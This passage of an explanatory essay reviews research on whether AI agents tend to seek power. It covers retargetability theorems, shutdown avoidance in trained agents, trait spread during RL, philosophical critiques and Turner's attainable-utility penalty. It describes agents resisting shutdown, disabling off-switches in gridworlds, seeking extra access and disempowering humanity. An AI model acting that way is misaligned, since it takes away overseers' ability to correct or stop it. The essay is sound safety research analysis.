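The proof is a count. Suppose $k$ members of an orbit favour $A$. The permutation $\phi_1$ turns them into $k$ members that favour $B$, and these are all different because a permutation can be undone. The permutation $\phi_2$ produces another $k$, and the third condition rules out any overlap with the first batch. After all $n$ permutations, at least $nk$ members favour $B$:

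$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\}\right| \;\ge\; n\,\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') < f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|.$$

Therefore, $B$ is at least as likely as $A$ for at least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2, which gives the two-thirds in the table.

This improves the bound for the graph of eight states in the previous section. Swapping the reward of Off with that of each of the three rooms where the agent can stay forever gives $n = 3$, so for at least three-quarters of the orbit of every reward function, an agent that maximises average reward can do best without ending in Off. The 2021 theorem guaranteed this for at least half. The new bound is close to the best possible, since Off is optimal for about 24% of goals when the rewards are uniform random numbers.

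The count includes only whole copies. If two of five endings are deaths, the other three contain one complete copy of the pair, so the guarantee drops to half. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the true ratio in such cases is three to two.

### Agents that don't maximise

The condition covers many decision rules. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks better endings with exponentially higher probability but sometimes picks a bad one. A *satisficer* picks at random among the endings that are good enough. The table shows the player's chance of survival under five rules, depending on the utility of death. The satisficer accepts any ending worth at least 3.

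| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks the best ending | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| picks the worst ending | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| picks any ending at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each column stands for two of the six orders. An agent that picks the worst ending still survives in four orders, because death is the worst ending in only two. Turner and Tadepalli report that two-thirds of the orders also favour survival for the satisficer, but their figures show two orders that favour survival and four ties. The theorem still holds, because it doesn't count ties.

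They prove the same tendency for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes *quantilisers*, which choose at random from the top fraction of options. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers, so making an agent optimise less strongly doesn't, by itself, remove the tendency.

The word "seek" seems too strong for the rule in the last row of the table. A player who picks an ending at random survives more often only because more endings involve surviving, and the player's goals have no influence. The rule also assumes a lot of skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A player who pressed random buttons would probably die quickly. All five rules assume that the agent can bring about whichever ending it picks, and a learning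 algorithm has to acquire that ability.

Some procedures aren't retargetable at all. If a player always walks into the ghost, whatever the utilities are, no permutation will change that.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli examine skill in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys, swords, torches and amulets in a temple full of traps. The game is notoriously hard for learning algorithms because points are rare. The explorer starts in a room with one key and needs it to leave.

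Their only proof about a learning process concerns the explorer's first move. The learner has 100 rounds to try five actions (up, down, left, right and jump). In most rounds it repeats the action with the highest estimated reward, and otherwise it tries a random one. It then settles on the best action it has found. Swapping the reward for "down" with the reward for each of the other actions shows that the learner is four-fold retargetable away from "down". The proof treats 100 rounds as practically always enough to find the best action, but if the learner explores one time in ten, the paper's lower bound on the probability of finding it is about 92%.

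A learner that is retargetable over actions can tend toward the opposite behavior from one that is retargetable over outcomes. Suppose the explorer has five possible first moves, and all except "down" kill it. A learner rewarded only for which button it presses will usually press one of the other four and die. An agent rewarded for later states will usually press "down", because that keeps the most later states reachable. Turner and Tadepalli therefore regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, and also less useful to designers.

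The reward can depend on the outcome, which here is what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, since there are other rooms to show and more combinations of items and points. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every possible screen can have any reward, an agent that always achieves the highest-reward screen tends to leave. Here $n$ is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. They argue that $n$ is large but don't calculate it.

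They prove a similar result for simpler rewards, which give each kind of item a fixed weight. The explorer can finish with the key or with nothing if it stays in the first room, and with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet if it leaves. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives $n = 3$, so the best policy leaves for at least three-quarters of the ways to assign four positive weights to the items.

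These two proofs are about agents that find the best policy. For trained agents, the paper offers informal arguments, starting with a case where training fails. A 2015 study reported that the original DQN scored zero in this game, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key. If the reward depends only on items, an agent that never gets one receives zero reward at every step, whatever the weights are. DQN would therefore learn the same behaviour under any weights, so changing them can't get it out of the room.

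They then imagine an algorithm that can also explore the three rooms to the right, which contain a sword. They reason that if it stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights will send it after the sword. This would make it retargetable. But they also list carrying both the sword and the key among its possible results, and with positive weights that always scores higher than the key alone, so a competent agent would never have stayed in the first room. The conclusion is right, but the agent leaves because there is more to collect outside, not because the weights are swapped.

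Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game, to be even more retargetable, since it can discover most of the level and remember how to get back to places it has found. They infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, because a method is useful to the extent that designers can change the reward and get an agent that does something else. They also describe an agent that receives 1 for being in the starting state and 0 otherwise, which nearly any method will teach to stay put. If the designers move the reward to the end of the game, only a method that explores very well will teach the agent to win.

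| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Retargetable procedures favour the larger set for most parameters | proved |
| Rules based on expected utility are retargetable | proved, given complete copies |
| A simple learner is retargetable over its first action | proved, if 100 rounds are enough |
| Reward maximisers tend to leave the first room | proved, given many more screens outside |
| DQN isn't retargetable out of the room | inferred from published scores |
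| Better explorers are retargetable | informal argument |
| Stronger training methods are more retargetable and will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world | speculation, as the paper acknowledges |

The last row matters for AI safety, but most of the paper's mathematics doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest a more direct way to extend the results from optimal agents to trained ones. If a learning procedure gets ever closer to a retargetable one as it runs, it should show the same tendency after some finite amount of training. They expect this to hold under mild conditions but don't prove it. Value iteration would qualify because it is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, but training a large neural network has no such guarantee.

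### Goals that training leaves open

The theorems are based on counting all the permutations of a reward function, but designers don't pick a permutation at random. They train an agent until it does what they want, which rules out most goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the tendency to seek power still holds for the remaining goals.

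They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions are the best ones in every state it visited during training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible goals. When other researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

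Now suppose the agent arrives in a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. Every state it can reach from there is also new. Krakovna and Kramar observe that permuting the rewards of unseen states doesn't change any reward the agent received in training, so the permuted goal is still in the compatible set. This is the second condition for retargetability, and it is why the argument can work inside a restricted set of goals.

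Their permutations swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward once. Suppose it could instead enter a room and stay there, and the discount rate is 0.9. The room's reward then counts ten times, so shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is more than ten times the room's. After the swap, the room has the large reward and the agent can collect it repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown.

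The swap works for every state whose discounted number of visits is greater than 1. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in the compatible set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. More states qualify as the discount rate rises. At a rate of 0.9, a room that the agent reaches after 25 steps has about 0.8 discounted visits and doesn't qualify. At 0.99, the same room has about 79 and qualifies.

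The theorem guarantees only that shutdown is best for at most half of goals, and the actual share can be much smaller. With one adjacent room, a discount rate of 0.9 and independent uniform rewards, it is one in twenty. Staying on is best for so many goals because the model assumes that shutdown gives its reward only once. In the 2021 theorems, an agent in a terminal state keeps collecting that state's reward forever. Shutdown would then be best for half of the goals in this example, so the result again depends on how the model represents being switched off.

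Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function.
- The learned goal is a random draw from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters more than it appears to. Suppose that shutdown gives the agent a single reward of −1 and the room gives it −2 per step for ten steps. Shutdown is better, with a total of −1 against −20. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown gives −2 and the room gives a total of −10, so shutdown is still better. Designers often give an agent a negative reward for every step to make it finish quickly, as Krakovna's own team did in the gridworld with the box.

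Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return from the new states to the training states, but their argument also seems to require that it can't reach the new states from the training states. For example, the agent might have been able to open a certain door during training but never did so. If a swap moves a large reward behind that door, walking past it is no longer the best action in the training states, so the permuted goal drops out of the compatible set. The argument is therefore sound if the new situation is a separate level of a game, but it can fail if the new situation is an unopened room in a familiar building.

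CoinRun is evidence against a random draw from the compatible set. Most reward functions in that set fit the agent's behaviour in familiar states and assign arbitrary numbers everywhere else, so an agent with a randomly chosen one would do something arbitrary in a new level. The real agent kept running to the end, a consistent pattern that shuffling the rewards of unseen states would destroy. An agent whose goal is to reach the ends of levels may still have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't run while it is off, but that reason comes from the content of its goal and not from the number of compatible reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown.

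### What reward does to a network

Krakovna and Kramar's first assumption, that the agent learns a goal, was by then being debated, partly because of Turner. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that good reinforcement-learning methods don't necessarily produce agents that aim to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli restate the argument in a footnote to their own paper. During training, reward determines how the algorithm adjusts the network, especially in policy-gradient methods, which directly change the probabilities of the actions the agent took. These adjustments affect how the network behaves in new situations, but they don't ensure that it pursues reward there.

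On this view, it is a mistake to read the reward function in the 2021 theorems as describing what a trained agent wants. Krakovna and Kramar cite the essay for this point when explaining why those theorems don't immediately imply that a trained agent will seek power.

In the May 2022 thesis, Turner responds to the suggestion that people could simply turn off a misbehaving AI. He points out that the vast majority of objective functions give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown. This argument assumes a superhumanly intelligent agent that optimises a specified or learned objective. The essay questions whether training on a reward produces an agent that optimises that reward.

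The thesis already allowed for the difference in one of its two opening scenarios, which Turner calls "implausibly specific". In that scenario, companies train agents on a wide range of tasks alongside other agents, and the agents come to pursue goals that happened to go along with reward during training, such as staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions.

The retargetability theorem is less vulnerable to this objection than the 2021 theorems are. Its parameter $\theta$ can be whatever the designers feed into training, and the finished agent need not care about it. The theorem does require that permuting the rewards changes the agent's behaviour in the right way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. Their prediction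 that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most reward functions is conditional on this speculation.

The phrase "most reward functions" causes a further difficulty. Turner and Tadepalli remark that a typical reward function over screens would look like random noise to a person, and that rewards with a simple structure train competent agents more easily. An algorithm that can't learn from noise won't change its behaviour in the required way when the noise is permuted. The theorem's "most" therefore refers to a set of reward functions for which training is least likely to be retargetable. The four item weights in Montezuma's Revenge avoid the problem, because every permutation of them is as easy to learn from as the original.

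### Which habits spread during training

Work from late 2026 studies which kinds of behaviour the training process makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that expresses the pressures that spread a trait during reinforcement learning as measurable quantities. Most discussion of these pressures so far has been qualitative.

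*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar idea in a model small enough to calculate exactly, with a fixed number of prompts and possible answers. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $T_t$ be the average level of a trait after $t$ training steps, $s$ the trait score of an answer and $\omega_t$ the factor by which the next step multiplies that answer's probability. If the scores stay fixed, then

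$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

Suppose that a model asks for more access than the task needs in 20% of its answers, and that one training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. The other answers become 0.95 times as likely, so the probabilities still add up to 1. The covariance between asking for extra access and the factor by which an answer's probability changes is 0.04, which equals the trait's rise from 20% to 24%. The trait spreads as long as it tends to appear in answers that training reinforces, even if the extra access didn't help with the task.

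Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can benefit from all 1,000. With 1,000 environments, the trick gets one update.

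The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a mathematical toy model. It compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that earns the same reward without such reasoning. Enough variety in training makes the reasoning dominate by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in initial probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

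This partly reopens the question in Turner's essay, since it describes conditions under which training would produce an agent that aims for reward. It also suggests a way power-seeking could arise that does not depend on counting possible goals. Gaining access, keeping resources in reserve and staying active plausibly work in many environments, and varied training should make these strategies more common if they coincide with reward often enough. That is close to the scenario in Turner's thesis. The extension to power is still an inference, because the predictions in both works concern reward-seeking.

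The two routes to power-seeking also lead to different predictions. If habits spread because training reinforces them, an agent will learn to avoid shutdown only if its training environments include chances to do so. Krakovna and Kramar's agent avoids shutdown without ever having encountered an off-switch, because of whatever its training left undecided.

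## Whether the theorems establish instrumental convergence

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers that many agents will probably pursue certain things because those things would help them achieve their goals. J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

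David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that an argument for catastrophe also depends on how much power an agent pursues.

| Claim about agents and power | The same claim about people and money |
|---|---|
| Some power is useful for most goals | Money would help most people do what they want |
| An agent will take a given chance to gain power | People will take a given chance to get money |
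| An agent will take enough power to disempower humanity | People will rob a bank if they can get away with it |

Thorstad wouldn't rob the bank, despite having plenty of uses for the money, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

The argument for catastrophe comes from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, and Thorstad (2026) sets out its steps in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first steps are that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building attractive ones with the wrong goals. The remaining steps are that some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, that their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental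 convergence supports the middle steps, but Thorstad argues that only the strongest of the three claims supports them well enough.

### When more power costs nothing

The mathematics comes closest to establishing that power is useful for most goals. The 2021 theorems establish it for agents that collect discounted rewards, and Tarsney proves similar results without that restriction. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree, a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in an outcome. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for each possible outcome. The agent's power at any point is the set of lotteries it can still choose from.

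Tarsney then asks what a random agent would do, meaning one that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Shuffling utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability, the distribution rules out no range of utility functions, and the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two options as the less powerful one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

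| What the more powerful option offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and more | strict |
| The other option's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other option's lotteries, and more | weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each in every direction | strict |

The relabelled copies correspond to the copies in the 2021 proof. In that proof, an option's extra lotteries alone don't guarantee a strict preference for it, because they may help only agents that would have chosen it anyway.

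Gallow had already complained that results like these can be trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then power is useful by definition. But so are free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena, and nobody expects superintelligent robots to seek those. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are elementary but replies that they still have consequences, because an agent that strictly prefers an option will run some risk to get it. The results also cover more familiar goals, such as survival. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, so if a surviving agent could get the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, survival offers everything that destruction offers, and usually more.

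Gallow's own results seem to contradict this. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we draw at random. Every way the world might be has the same expected value for Sia, values above and below that average are equally likely, and learning how much Sia wants one world tells us nothing about the others. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, such as staying alive and dying, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

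Tarsney and Gallow disagree because they count outcomes differently. For Tarsney, surviving and then doing nothing can lead to the same outcomes as being destroyed. Gallow counts these as different worlds because Sia might care about being alive, and on that count neither option's outcomes include all of the other's. Gallow thinks the finer description suits the argument about catastrophe because a real agent might care about its actions as well as their results. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to stop to seize resources.

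### What random desires make likely

Sia does become predictable when one choice leads to others. In the case Gallow calls *Take or Wait?*, a different prize is on offer each day, and Sia can take it or wait. The game ends when Sia takes a prize. With ten prizes and random desires, the first has a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 90%. Similarly, the theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* implies that, for at least 90% of the goals in every orbit, a very patient agent with nine other places to stay can do best by avoiding shutdown.

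Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that random goals favour keeping options open, but denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives, the same choice comes up again. Over twenty rounds there are 21 possible plans, and only one of them takes the safe option at once. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan and sticks to it, the probability of playing in the first round is 20 in 21.

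Gallow's point is that the bias depends on where the choices lie in a particular situation, and that survival doesn't always come with more of them. A defender of the theorems could fairly object that the game's safe option is unrealistic, since staying alive normally leaves an agent with further choices, but in doing so they would concede Gallow's point.

Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, which doesn't obviously favour resources or technology. Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to choose the first prize. If the values of the three possible results are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping the desires is best two times in three. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*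 that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

A bias towards an act is also different from a high probability of that act. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either. In *Take or Wait?*, refusing the first prize is likely because it can lead to nine different results, each of which is unlikely. The argument about shutdown works the same way, since "anything except Off" includes a great many futures. A similar conclusion about disempowering people would require showing that most of those futures involve it, and many of them might not.

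### Options that have no ranking

Tarsney's results apply only when one set of lotteries contains the other, or a copy of it. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure that ranks every pair of options by power predicts what random agents choose.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has to pick one of two powers. It can remove any one outcome, making the other three equally likely. Or it can favour any one outcome, giving it a probability of 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each.

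| Agent | Expected utility of removing one | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants to guard against the single bad outcome, and the second wants the best chance of the single good one. Either type can be overwhelmingly common under a distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions. We can't predict which power an agent will take without knowing something about where its goals come from.

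The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The lotteries available under absolute power include those available under every other option, so no expected utility maximiser does better without it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available probabilities.

Whether an agent will gamble for absolute power depends on how well it can expect to do otherwise. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that can expect 0.5 without trying will try whenever its chance of success is above 50%, while one that can expect 0.95 will try only if its chance is above 95%. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may tell us little about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where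 even the most powerful can't control everything and pursuing power has serious downsides.

Of the mathematical results, this comes closest to the claim that an agent will take a given chance to gain power. It applies to an agent with random goals that maximises expected utility, and only if gaining the power requires no sacrifice, or a small enough one given the agent's goals. Tarsney leaves open how agents that dislike power-seeking itself would behave. An agent with random goals is presumably as likely to be drawn to power as averse to it, but designers might instil the aversion on purpose.

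### Should every permutation count equally?

Tarsney's argument from random agents relies on the same assumption as the orbit argument in the 2021 proof, that a goal is no more probable than its shuffled versions. Gallow similarly samples desires without favoring any world. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that designers may be more likely to choose some members of an orbit than others, and a small example shows how much this matters.

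Thorstad imagines an agent on the 2021 paper's eight-state graph with a reward of 3 in Off, 2 in each left room, 1 in each right room and 0 everywhere else. If it is very patient, it will go to Off. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these rewards. In 321 of them, about 19%, Off is the single best place to end up, and in another 149 it ties for best. If all arrangements count equally, the agent usually has a better place to go than Off, which agrees with the three-quarters guarantee in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

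Now suppose that the designers want the original arrangement. They get it with probability $q$, and otherwise they get one of the 1,680 at random. The probability that Off is the only best place is

$$q + 0.19\,(1-q),$$

which is more than one half as soon as $q$ exceeds about 0.38. Adding rooms makes hardly any difference. With thousands of them, a random arrangement would almost never favour Off, but designers who succeed more than half the time would still usually get an agent that goes there. Extra rooms multiply the ways to fail without making failure more frequent.

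The theorem also holds for this mixture of goals. But the mixture is only one member of an orbit, and most of the other members correspond to designers with different aims, while real designers care only about the member that corresponds to their own.

Thorstad makes the same point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Someone values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Shuffling the numbers makes some crime the best choice in three-quarters of cases, and adding more crimes to the list raises that share. This doesn't show that the person is lucky not to be a criminal, because an ordinary upbringing was never likely to produce the shuffled values. The 2024 paper calls this general fault "designer neutrality". Thorstad says a theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment.

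Turner and colleagues anticipated the objection. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that goals without bad incentives may still be hard to specify. In the example, this means that $q$ may be low. The theorem does not fix $q$, so this is a claim about engineering that needs its own evidence. But the reply is stronger than the formula suggests, because designers who succeed nine times in ten would still produce an agent with no need to go to Off about one time in twelve. Tarsney remarks that even odds would be "more than enough to worry about" for the first superintelligent agent.

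Most people want a machine that does something, such as fetch coffee, and it has to be running to do that. Deliberately chosen goals may therefore favour staying on more often than equal counting suggests, unless the designers also make the agent value being switched off on request. Thorstad's objection shows that the count is a poor forecast, but not that the true share of goals favouring staying on is lower.

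Krakovna and Kramar's theorem avoids only part of the problem, because it still gives equal weight to the goals that training leaves open.

The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) goes further and questions whether "a random goal" means anything. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on what one picks uniformly at random. It is 1/3 for the chord's two endpoints, 1/2 for a point along a radius, and 1/4 for the chord's midpoint. The post concludes that counts of goals mean little without some account of the process that produces them.

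Permutations of a fixed list of states avoid the paradox because there are finitely many of them and only one way to count them. But the paradox returns when someone has to decide which states to list. Thorstad shows this by replacing Off with Dreamland, a set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. With a hundred such states and uniform random rewards, a very patient agent does best in Dreamland about 97% of the time. The argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown then also implies that they tend to enter Dreamland.

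Thorstad gives defenders two options. They can accept the result, in which case engineers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sleeping states alike and treat them as one. But then the number of states doesn't matter, so it doesn't matter that Off is only one state.

The second way out is better, but it changes what the theorem is about. An agent whose goals concern the outside world has many uses for the rooms and none for a hundred kinds of sleep, so it has a reason to avoid both Off and Dreamland. That reason depends on the assumption that its goals concern the outside world, which doesn't follow from the symmetry of the graph and needs a separate defense.

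In the comments on the 2026 post, one reader argues that almost any way of sampling goals leaves friendly ones rare, unless somebody builds very specific information into the sampling. The post's author replies that most possible genomes for animals at least as clever as a mouse would produce creatures without legs, yet evolution reliably produced legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that is as reliable at producing AIs that don't kill people. The author still allows that counting possible goals is some evidence, which seems right. It gives a starting estimate to someone who knows nothing about training, but evidence about training can easily outweigh it.

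### From gaining power to disempowering people

No theorem shows that agents will take enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that an agent could want POWER in order to help people, drink green tea or save the whales. The result about shutdown implies only that an agent that already wants to disempower people would be harder to stop, not that an agent would want to.

The best reply is that resisting shutdown puts the agent in conflict with people. Those who want to switch it off will keep trying, so it has a reason to take away their ability to do so. Thorstad answers that this leads to catastrophe only if the agent thinks it must completely disempower humanity to survive. A robot could avoid shutdown by hiding in a factory, which would take very little from anyone. Gallow doubts that an agent that likes options would want people gone, because other agents tend to create choices.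 A plan to eliminate humanity would also depend on how people responded, so its outcome would be very uncertain.

How strongly the agent wants power matters too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is reassuring only if AI systems have a similar concern. Thorstad thinks they might, and argues that power-seeking theorems treat agents as clever enough to overcome humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. As evidence, Thorstad cites GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Thorstad asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumours for research.

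That answer shows that the model can recognise a moral reason. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do in pursuit of a goal, and Thorstad's 2024 paper itself separates moral understanding from moral motivation. Thorstad holds that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that the motivation will be missing, since the theorems leave it out.

Finally, Tarsney points out that one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them would go along with any topping that one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive once people want different things and refuse to give way. Like Turner and colleagues before, Tarsney leaves to later work the question of when seeking power means disempowering others.

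## Penalising gains in power, and whose power counts

Turner had answered the question Tarsney left open well before the power theorems appeared at NeurIPS. The answer is in *Reframing Impact*, a series of forum posts he published as TurnTrout between July 2019 and 2020. The series begins by defining an event as having an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. A catastrophe destroys that ability. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for nearly everyone because it ruins nearly every goal. Other events are catastrophes only for agents with peculiar goals, such as an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoelace.

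This led Turner to propose the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, that if a goal isn't aligned with what people want, the best policy for it tends to cause a catastrophe because it gains power. Suppose you build a settlement, and someone takes it over, fortifies it and hires guards. The newcomer can now do many things with the land, including giving it back, while you can do almost nothing with it. Even two agents with the same reward function can end up fighting if each gets reward for its own power, because either could gain by removing the other.

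The conjecture assumes that people's prospects stay reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future, since a bad event in one place seldom spoils what they value elsewhere. It also assumes that realistic agents take control from people only to get more power for their own goals. Turner sets aside malicious agents and the combined effects of many AI systems.

If this is right, designers can give an agent a task and penalise it for gaining power, without having to tell it what people value. An agent that makes paperclips would make its existing process somewhat more efficient, but it wouldn't build dozens of factories or copy itself. So the power results became an argument for impact measures, the field Turner had started from.

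### From a tendency to a guarantee

Turner described the last step as taking the contrapositive. If catastrophes come from seeking power, then an agent that doesn't seek power won't cause one. This inference is valid for a strict rule, but Turner acknowledged that the conjecture describes a tendency.

Suppose that the best policies for 900 of 1,000 goals are catastrophic, with 810 of them gaining power and the other 90 doing their damage some other way, and that the best policies for the remaining 100 goals are harmless and gain no power. Then 90 of the 190 policies that gain no power, or 47%, are catastrophic, even though the conjecture looks well supported because nine in ten catastrophes come from gaining power.

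The conjecture also covers only policies that are best for a goal when there is no penalty. Once designers add a penalty, an agent with one of the 810 dangerous goals looks for the best plan that escapes it.

Krakovna doubted the conjecture itself. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change threaten everybody without anyone taking over the world. An AI that designs viruses in a laboratory might let one escape and kill most people, without becoming any better at designing viruses. Turner still thought that power-seeking might be the main danger from a sufficiently intelligent system, and put the conjecture's probability at 70%. Assuming the conjecture was true, Turner was 85% confident that an agent that really didn't gain power would avoid catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives about 60%, assuming that someone has turned the idea into a formula that works. Turner gave only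 a 25% chance that a simple one exists.

### Penalising the agent for getting better at its task

*Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman*, one of the last posts in the series, is Turner's attempt at a formula. It abandons the random auxiliary goals that had worked in SafeLife, because a very capable agent might get around them. If the auxiliary reward were 1 for every step the agent stays active, a fair proxy for power, the agent could build a machine that watches it and interferes whenever it tries to maximise survival. Its measured ability to survive would stay the same while its ability to do everything else grew.

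Turner's reply was to measure the agent's ability to pursue its own task reward $R$. An agent gains power in order to do better at $R$, and it can't become better able to pursue $R$ while its ability to pursue $R$ stays the same. With $s_a$ for the state after action $a$ and $s_\varnothing$ for the state after doing nothing, the final version gives the agent

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\,0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

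The numerator leaves out the reward for the current step, so the agent can collect reward freely as long as its prospects don't improve. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if greedily collecting reward at each step is safe. The formula ignores losses because Turner wanted the agent to be free to use up opportunities and to follow mild plans that leave it worse placed. The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting one step. Turner chose it because waiting and acting often have almost the same value, which had let the model-free agent disable its off-switch with almost no penalty. If waiting is already optimal, the denominator is zero and the agent waits.

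For example, suppose a robot needs three actions to make a paperclip: reach for the wire, grip it and bend it. It earns 1 for the last action, and the discount rate is 0.9. At the start, the discounted reward it can still earn is 0.81. Reaching raises this to 0.9, while waiting leaves it at 0.81, so the numerator is 0.09. Waiting one step would delay the paperclip and lower the robot's total discounted reward, measured from the start, from 0.81 to 0.729. The denominator is therefore 0.081, and the penalty is about $1.11\lambda$. Gripping the wire has the same penalty, and bending it has none.

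The figure 1.11 is $1/\gamma$. Whenever neither acting nor waiting earns any immediate reward, the denominator is exactly $\gamma$ times the numerator for the best action. That action's penalty is therefore $\lambda/\gamma$, whether the agent is picking up wire or disabling its off-switch. Turner intended the penalty to be large when an agent's best plan is to take over the world and it follows that plan. But the penalty depends on how closely the agent follows its best plan, and that plan may be harmless.

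Turner reported one test, in the Correction gridworld. The new agent disabled its off-switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, whereas the earlier model-free agent did so for any $\lambda$ up to 1. This apparent improvement could reflect the length of the route to the goal. If the route had about eight penalised steps, eight penalties of 0.125 would cancel the reward of 1, and an agent with a higher $\lambda$ would not walk the same distance even in a world with no off-switch.

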